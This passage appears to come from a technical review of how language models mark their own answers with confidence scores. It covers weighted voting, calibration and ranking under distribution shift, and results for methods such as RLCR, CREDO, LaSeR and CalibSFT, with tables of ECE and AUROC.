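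A separate verifier can also compare solutions side by side, which a model marking its own output in a single pass cannot do. In one tournament problem, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 128 solutions, of which 45 were right and 67 gave the same wrong answer. The wrong solutions assumed that three unknowns were all greater than 1, although the problem required only that they be positive. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score one of these wrong solutions 20 times. It received 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 attempts when scored alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 attempts when scored in groups of four. In one such group, the model noticed the unjustified assumption because a correct solution had a different answer.

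### Voting with stated confidence

When a model samples several answers, the simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. A weighted vote adds up a score for each answer instead of counting votes:

chosen answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ qᵢ × 1[yᵢ = a],

where yᵢ is the i-th sampled answer, qᵢ is its score, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Suppose "Darwin" appears three times with confidences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Wallace" twice with 0.8 and 0.7. "Darwin" wins the majority vote, but "Wallace" wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7.

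Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA, then weighted votes among its answers by its stated confidence instead of a reward model's score. Averaged over HotpotQA and six other datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote or choosing the single most confident answer. It was also more accurate than selecting answers or weighting votes by the average probability of the response's tokens. Stated confidence takes less compute than a reward model, but they didn't test a reward model on the same samples, so it is unknown which performs better. Yang and colleagues found that LaSeR's scores also improved majority voting on two sets of mathematics problems.

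Weighted voting tolerates errors in the marks better than picking the answer with the highest mark, because a single overrated answer rarely decides the result. But Cheng and colleagues found that when scores varied enormously, one candidate could outweigh all the others, making the vote the same as best-of-N selection. A confidence score between 0 and 1 limits how much any one answer can count.

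Weighting votes by score can't overcome an error that the model makes often and confidently. In the tournament problem, with 67 matching wrong answers and 45 right ones, the right answer wins a weighted vote only if its average score is more than about 1.5 times that of the wrong answer. The wrong solution that Buvanesh and colleagues tracked averaged 9.95 out of 10 when scored alone. If the other 66 scored similarly, the right answer would lose even if every correct solution scored 10.

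## Reliability when the inputs differ from the training data

Most results so far come from tests on the kind of question the model trained on. Real users also ask about other subjects and pose harder problems, and the same mark may correspond to a different level of quality on those questions. Researchers call a difference between the training inputs and later inputs a distribution shift.

The mismatch between training and use can take several forms. The topic can change while the task stays the same, as when a model trained on science questions gets medical ones. The task can change, for example from mathematics to programming. Questions can become harder within a familiar subject. Developers may also continue training a model after it has learned to mark its answers, so that the marks describe an earlier version of it.

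### What a shift does to a fixed threshold

A shift in the inputs can damage calibration, ranking or both. Suppose a model marks 500 answers 0.9 and another 500 answers 0.5, and an operator releases only answers marked above 0.8. On the training subject, the marks are perfectly calibrated. The table adds three invented shifts.

| Invented example | Marks | Share right | ECE | AUROC | Released | Right among those |
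|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training subject | 0.9 and 0.5 | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 500 | 90% |
| Harder questions, same marks | 0.9 and 0.5 | 60% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.71 | 500 | 60% |
| Same accuracy, lower marks | 0.7 and 0.3 | 90% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0 | – |
| One mark for everything | 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – |

With the harder questions, the marks rank the answers almost as well as before, but the operator gets 60% accuracy instead of the expected 90%. The operator can't see this drop from the output, since the system still releases half of its answers. With the lower marks, the system withholds every answer, including a group that is 90% correct.

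An operator can deal with both lost calibration and lost ranking by grading a sample of the new answers and working out what each mark now means. This doesn't help when every answer has the same mark, so lost ranking is harder to repair. Lost calibration is more dangerous when the operator isn't checking.

### HotpotQA models on six other tests

Damani and colleagues tested the models they had trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions with no accompanying text, and SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts. CommonsenseQA and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. MATH-500 and GSM8K contain math problems. The six datasets therefore differ from HotpotQA in topic, task and difficulty at once. The table gives averages over the six, with the ECE on HotpotQA for comparison.

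| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | ECE on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Classifier, squared error | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Training for correctness alone (RLVR) made the model more overconfident on other subjects but not noticeably more accurate. When the RLVR model stated a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, only about 30% of its answers were right. RLCR had the best average on every measure, but its ECE on these subjects was seven times its ECE on HotpotQA.

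An ECE of 0.21 is also less impressive than it looks next to RLVR's. If the RLCR model had written 0.62 (its accuracy on HotpotQA) after every answer, its average ECE on the six tests would have been about 0.24, which is as good as the better classifier and almost as good as RLCR. This constant mark would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5, so the ability that RLCR carried over to new subjects was mainly ranking answers.

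The separate tests show where the calibration went wrong.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | RLVR ECE | Classifier ECE, logarithmic | Classifier ECE, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
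| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

RLCR was well calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA. Its calibration got worse as accuracy rose above or fell below that level. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence rose from about 0.46 on SimpleQA to about 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, far too little to match the rise in accuracy from 12% to 91%. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have withheld many correct answers on CommonsenseQA.

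Some of the low ECE values in the table are accidental. The classifier trained with squared error has a very low ECE on SimpleQA, but it gave low scores on GSM8K too, where 80% of the answers it scored were right and its ECE was 0.63. RLVR's ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA is low for the opposite reason. The model almost always claimed to be nearly certain, and on this test it was right 91% of the time. Damani and colleagues call this agreement spurious. A developer who tried either method on only one new subject could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

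All three models gave a wrong name when asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, a question from SimpleQA. The untrained model gave a confidence of 0.95 and the RLVR model gave 100 out of 100. The RLCR model gave 0.25. It had written in its reasoning that it would need to look the answer up, and then in its analysis that the name it gave was not well known in oceanography.

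Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may have carried over better than the classifiers because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because it learns to judge answers that keep changing as it improves, or because answering and judging share internal representations. Their ablation suggests that the written reasoning explains at least part of the advantage. When they told the model to skip its analysis, the average ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the better classifier's 0.24, and the Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly below that classifier's 0.27. As on HotpotQA, though, the model had not been trained to mark its answers without the analysis.

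RLCR's confidence scores were also less consistent outside HotpotQA. Its scores for mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but tended to exceed 1 on the other tests. The excess was still smaller than RLVR's.

With OLMo-2-7B as the starting model, the average ECE on the six tests was 0.20, compared with 0.48 after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17, compared with 0.29 after RLVR. That 0.17 was lower than the model's ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, so error can be higher on a familiar subject if training hasn't fully corrected the model's overconfidence there.

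### Mathematics models on general questions

The models trained on mathematics faced five tests: HotpotQA and the four collections above that are not mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Classifier, squared error | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
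| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a clearer prompt | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Plain RLCR was only slightly better than the squared-error classifier here. The version that was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's analyses produced the best marks, but it answered 7 percentage points fewer questions correctly than plain RLCR.

Damani and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often worked out the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as though the question were a mathematics problem. When they added an instruction not to write arbitrary numbers there for non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%, but the ECE also rose, to 0.21, and the AUROC fell to 0.62. One possible reason is that a number is an easy mistake to spot when the question is about a person,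 so some of the original advantage may have come from errors that the model shouldn't have been making.

On SimpleQA, the RLCR model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.52. Its marks were far too high and separated correct answers from incorrect ones barely better than chance.

On GSM8K, the RLCR model trained on mathematics was better calibrated than the one trained on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.12 compared with 0.20. But its confidence scores were worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.74. The two models wrote different answers, and the mathematics model made fewer mistakes, so part of the difference in AUROC may come from which mistakes remained.

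### Between mathematics and programming

Fan and colleagues trained one set of Qwen3-8B models on mathematics and another on programming, then tested each set on the other subject without any adaptation. The table gives the ECE, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Programming, trained on programming | Programming, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on programming |
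|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.182 | 0.315 | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.153 | 0.330 | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.064 | 0.138 | 0.103 | 0.117 |

CREDO, which reads its confidence from two reserved tokens, had the lowest error in every column. When both models were trained and tested on programming, RLCR's error was almost as low. When they were trained on mathematics and tested on programming, RLCR's error tripled and CREDO's roughly doubled. When trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO had an AUROC of 0.86 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.82 and 0.19 for RLCR. CREDO's higher accuracy didn't carry over to the subject it wasn't trained on, where it solved about as many problems as RLVR (56.0% compared with 56.4% in mathematics, and 50.4% compared with 49.5% in programming).

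Three of the four methods became much less calibrated when models trained on mathematics were tested on programming, but only slightly less in the other direction. A likely reason is that accuracy changed more in the first case. The RLCR model trained on mathematics solved 82% of new problems from its training collection but only 50% of the programming problems, while the one trained on programming scored 45% on its own collection and 52% in mathematics. If a model has learned roughly how often it is right on its training collection, its confidence will be far off after the move to programming but nearly correct after the move to mathematics.

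The results on separate tests support this. The table shows results for the RLCR model trained on mathematics, with CREDO's ECE for comparison. The DeepScaleR test uses new problems from the collection used for mathematics training. HumanEval+ is a fairly easy set of programming tasks.

| Test | Subject | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC | CREDO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | 82% | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
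| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 38% | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 86% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepCoder | Programming | 39% | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

RLCR stayed well calibrated on a new subject of similar difficulty but became badly calibrated on harder problems in the familiar subject. The AIME is a small test, but DeepCoder's 500 test problems show the same pattern. An operator who checks only whether new questions belong to the training subject could therefore miss the more serious shift, which is an increase in difficulty.

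RLCR ranked its answers better, as measured by AUROC, on both hard tests, even though its calibration was worst there. Hard collections probably mix problems the model can solve with others far beyond its ability, and those are easier to tell apart than two problems of medium difficulty. An operator could therefore still have used the marks to choose the answers most likely to be correct, but not to state how likely they were to be correct.

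Difficulty also affected CREDO, but less. Its calibration varied more between training runs. Over three runs, its ECE on mathematics after training on programming had a standard deviation of 0.030, compared with 0.004 for RLCR.

### Taking the training accuracy out of the score

LaSeR, the method that reads the probability of a single reserved token, handles the training accuracy differently. In each training step, Yang and colleagues weight the errors so that all the right solutions together count as much as all the wrong ones. They do this to keep the score from leaning toward the larger group, but it also changes what the score means. If A is the share of right solutions in training and p is a solution's true chance of being right, the score s with the lowest weighted squared error satisfies

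s / (1 − s) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − A) / A].

A score of 0.5 then means that a solution is as likely to be right as the average one, so p = 0.8 when accuracy is 80%. If accuracy falls to 40% on a new subject, an operator who knows this can solve the same equation with A = 0.4 and read a score of 0.5 as p = 0.4. This correction requires an estimate of the new accuracy. It also assumes that the features the model uses to tell right solutions from wrong ones are as reliable as before, which may well be false on a new subject.

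Outside mathematics, LaSeR had an AUROC of about 0.6 among answers to the same question. The model had trained on many fields, so this result shows how hard those fields are to judge rather than how well the score transfers to new fields.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

The transfer tests measure how much the marks deteriorate, but not what the model bases them on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated that basis directly in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions from five dataset variants: questions on a broad range of academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and arithmetic problems, each in versions with 4 and 10 options, and medical questions (MedMCQA). They assigned each category of question entirely to training or to testing, so the tests always involved new topics.

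With a fixed list of options, a program can compute two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If all options are equally likely, the consistency is 0, and if one has all the probability, it is 1. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

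Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the trained models produced a score through a linear probe, a small component added to read the model's internal state.

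One model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on medical questions, gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It also never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, although its real accuracy was often close to zero. On arithmetic with four options, the same model's correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

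Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. Their arithmetic categories differ in operation and difficulty, but a new category still resembles the old ones, whereas philosophy or ophthalmology may have little in common with the other topics. When they tested the arithmetic models on academic and medical questions, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every test.

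They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data by comparing numerical representations of its text with those of the 100 most similar training questions. The further away a question was, the closer the models' confidence was to their consistency rather than their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. The effects of subject and distance are hard to separate completely, because the arithmetic questions were also the ones most like their training data.

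Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when a model knows a subject well, because most of the answers it gives consistently are right. It is a poor substitute when the model makes the same error every time. Yax and colleagues suspect that nothing inside a model distinguishes a firmly held false belief from a true one. On questions close to its training data, the model can do better by learning how it usually performs on such questions, as an outside observer could. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to follow consistency early in training, but learned to track accuracy later and only on questions close to the training data.

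The confidence still has some use on new topics. Of the two signals, consistency carried over, and it still separates questions to which the model has a definite answer from those to which it doesn't. But an operator can't rely on it to catch confident mistakes in subjects where nobody has graded the model's answers.

The experiment differs from a quality mark in several ways. The probe gave its estimate before the model answered, and it predicted accuracy on the question rather than the correctness of a particular answer. The confidence training also left the adapted models unable to answer questions, so the original weights produced the answers and the altered weights produced the predictions. A mark written after an answer can reflect which option the model chose, so it could be low when the model samples an option it favors less. That wouldn't help when the model almost always favors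 a wrong option. The models also answered without written reasoning, which might sometimes have revealed a mistake.

### Training that redirects an existing signal

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions and then state its confidence. Their reward is algebraically the same as RLCR's. After training, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

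To see what training had changed inside the model, the researchers applied the network's final step, which turns internal states into token probabilities, to the states in earlier layers. This showed roughly which confidence digit the model favored at each stage. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability to low digits for many of the wrong answers.

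Two further measurements suggest that training changed little else. The model's predictions shifted mainly at the confidence digit and hardly at all in the reasoning. A standard measure of similarity between internal representations, on which 1 means geometrically identical, stayed close to 1 in every layer. Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker mid-reasoning whenever it was unsure. In that model, the late layers diverged progressively from the original, so the similarity measure could detect a larger change.

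They conclude that the pretrained model already had a weak signal related to confidence, and that training strengthened its connection to the output. The measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it, because two sets of representations can be very similar overall and still differ in a small feature that matters. They also altered the internal state at a single token, but describe the results as only suggestive.

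Together with the findings of Yax and colleagues, this result makes it plausible that training can quickly connect an existing signal to the mark, and that the connection keeps working on new subjects. If that signal is mostly output consistency, the mark will also miss errors that the model makes consistently. Neither study tested this link directly, and they used different tasks and different positions for the estimate.

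A system can use a quality mark to decide when to look for evidence, even if the mark misses some errors. Guo, Gu and colleagues had a trained model search for relevant text when its confidence was low, then answer again. Across five collections of factual questions, the model searched for 48.1% of the questions, and 41.6% of its final answers matched the reference exactly. The original model reached 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when it searched every time. Part of the gain probably comes from the trained model's better answers rather than from the choice of when to search. But searching every time lowered the original model's score on TriviaQA from 54.8% to 43.0%, so skipping the search has an advantage for some questions.

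The share of questions that triggered a search ranged from 25% on Natural Questions to 77% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Any operator who budgets for searches or human reviewers faces similar variation when the mix of questions changes.

### Correcting confidence habits before reinforcement learning

Marks may respond too little to difficulty partly because models tend to write high numbers from the start. Wang, Luo and colleagues address this before reinforcement learning with CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to use the whole confidence scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight in other subjects. The latter are mostly factual questions, some with a text to read, plus a set of reasoning puzzles.

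The table gives averages over the eight benchmarks outside mathematics for five ways of training confidence. ReDoubt first trains the answers with RLVR, then trains only the confidence. In CoCA, the model gives its confidence before the answer, so the number isn't a quality mark. C3RL, like RLCR, trains answers and confidence together.

| Method | AUROC alone | AUROC after CalibSFT | ECE alone | ECE after CalibSFT |
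|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| ReDoubt | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

CalibSFT improved every method on both measures, and accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on average. On the mathematics benchmarks it also lowered the ECE of all five methods, to between 0.09 and 0.19. The remaining errors outside mathematics are large enough to mislead an operator who takes the numbers literally.

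After CalibSFT, the methods differ less in calibration than in ranking. C3RL ended with one of the lowest ECEs in the table and by far the lowest AUROC, so its marks were about right on average but of little use for choosing between answers. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning is an even clearer example, since it reduced the original model's ECE outside mathematics from 0.47 to 0.25 while the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Wang, Luo and colleagues see this as a limit of supervised training that reinforcement learning makes up for.

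They also checked whether average confidence correlated with accuracy across benchmarks. For RLCR, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.51 to 0.73 on the others. These figures are imprecise because each group has only eight benchmarks, but both correlations rose for all five methods. On MinervaMath, a hard set of mathematics and science problems, CalibSFT lowered DCPO's ECE from 0.29 to 0.09 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. In tests by Fan and colleagues, this kind of shift had damaged RLCR's calibration the most.

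Finer scales transferred worse to tasks outside mathematics until the model had learned to use them. With RLCR alone, the ECE on these tasks was 0.24 for the words "low", "medium" and "high" and 0.33 for probabilities with two decimals. After CalibSFT, it was 0.20 for the words and 0.18 for the probabilities. The probabilities ranked answers better both with and without CalibSFT.

The method also worked with Google's Gemma4-E2B. Across six benchmarks, three of them outside mathematics, CalibSFT reduced RLCR's average ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. Factual questions without a supporting text remained difficult, with an ECE of 0.23 on Natural Questions.

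### Models that change after the mark is trained

The transfer tests above changed the questions but not the weights. In practice, developers keep updating models, and an update can make a model's marks inaccurate even if users ask the same questions as before. Suppose a model has learned to write 0.6 after a kind of answer it gets right 60% of the time. If later training raises that accuracy to 80% but doesn't change the marks, they will be too low by 0.2. Of the information behind the marks, the model's knowledge of its own usual performance is the most likely to go out of date, and it gave the best results near the training data in the work of Yax and colleagues.

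Further training may also push the marks upward. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that RLVR on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's ECE outside mathematics from 0.47 to 0.52, while accuracy there fell slightly. This model had no confidence training, so the result only hints at what RLVR would do to a trained mark. When they continued from CalibSFT with RLCR, which keeps rewarding accurate confidence, the marks improved. It therefore seems safer to keep training the mark along with the answers than to train it only once.

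Even the amount of reasoning a system allows can affect calibration. On the 2026 AIME with a limit of 10,000 tokens, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 without CalibSFT and 0.11 with it.

The tests of RLCR, DCPO and CREDO used mostly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models. Dai and Wang found that one of these larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was wrong on about a fifth of the questions for which it stated a confidence of 100. Operators of such models usually don't know which questions the developer used to train confidence, or whether the developer trained it at all. They therefore can't tell how much their own questions differ from the training data, and have to grade a sample of answers, then another after each update, to find out how often answers marked 100 are correct.
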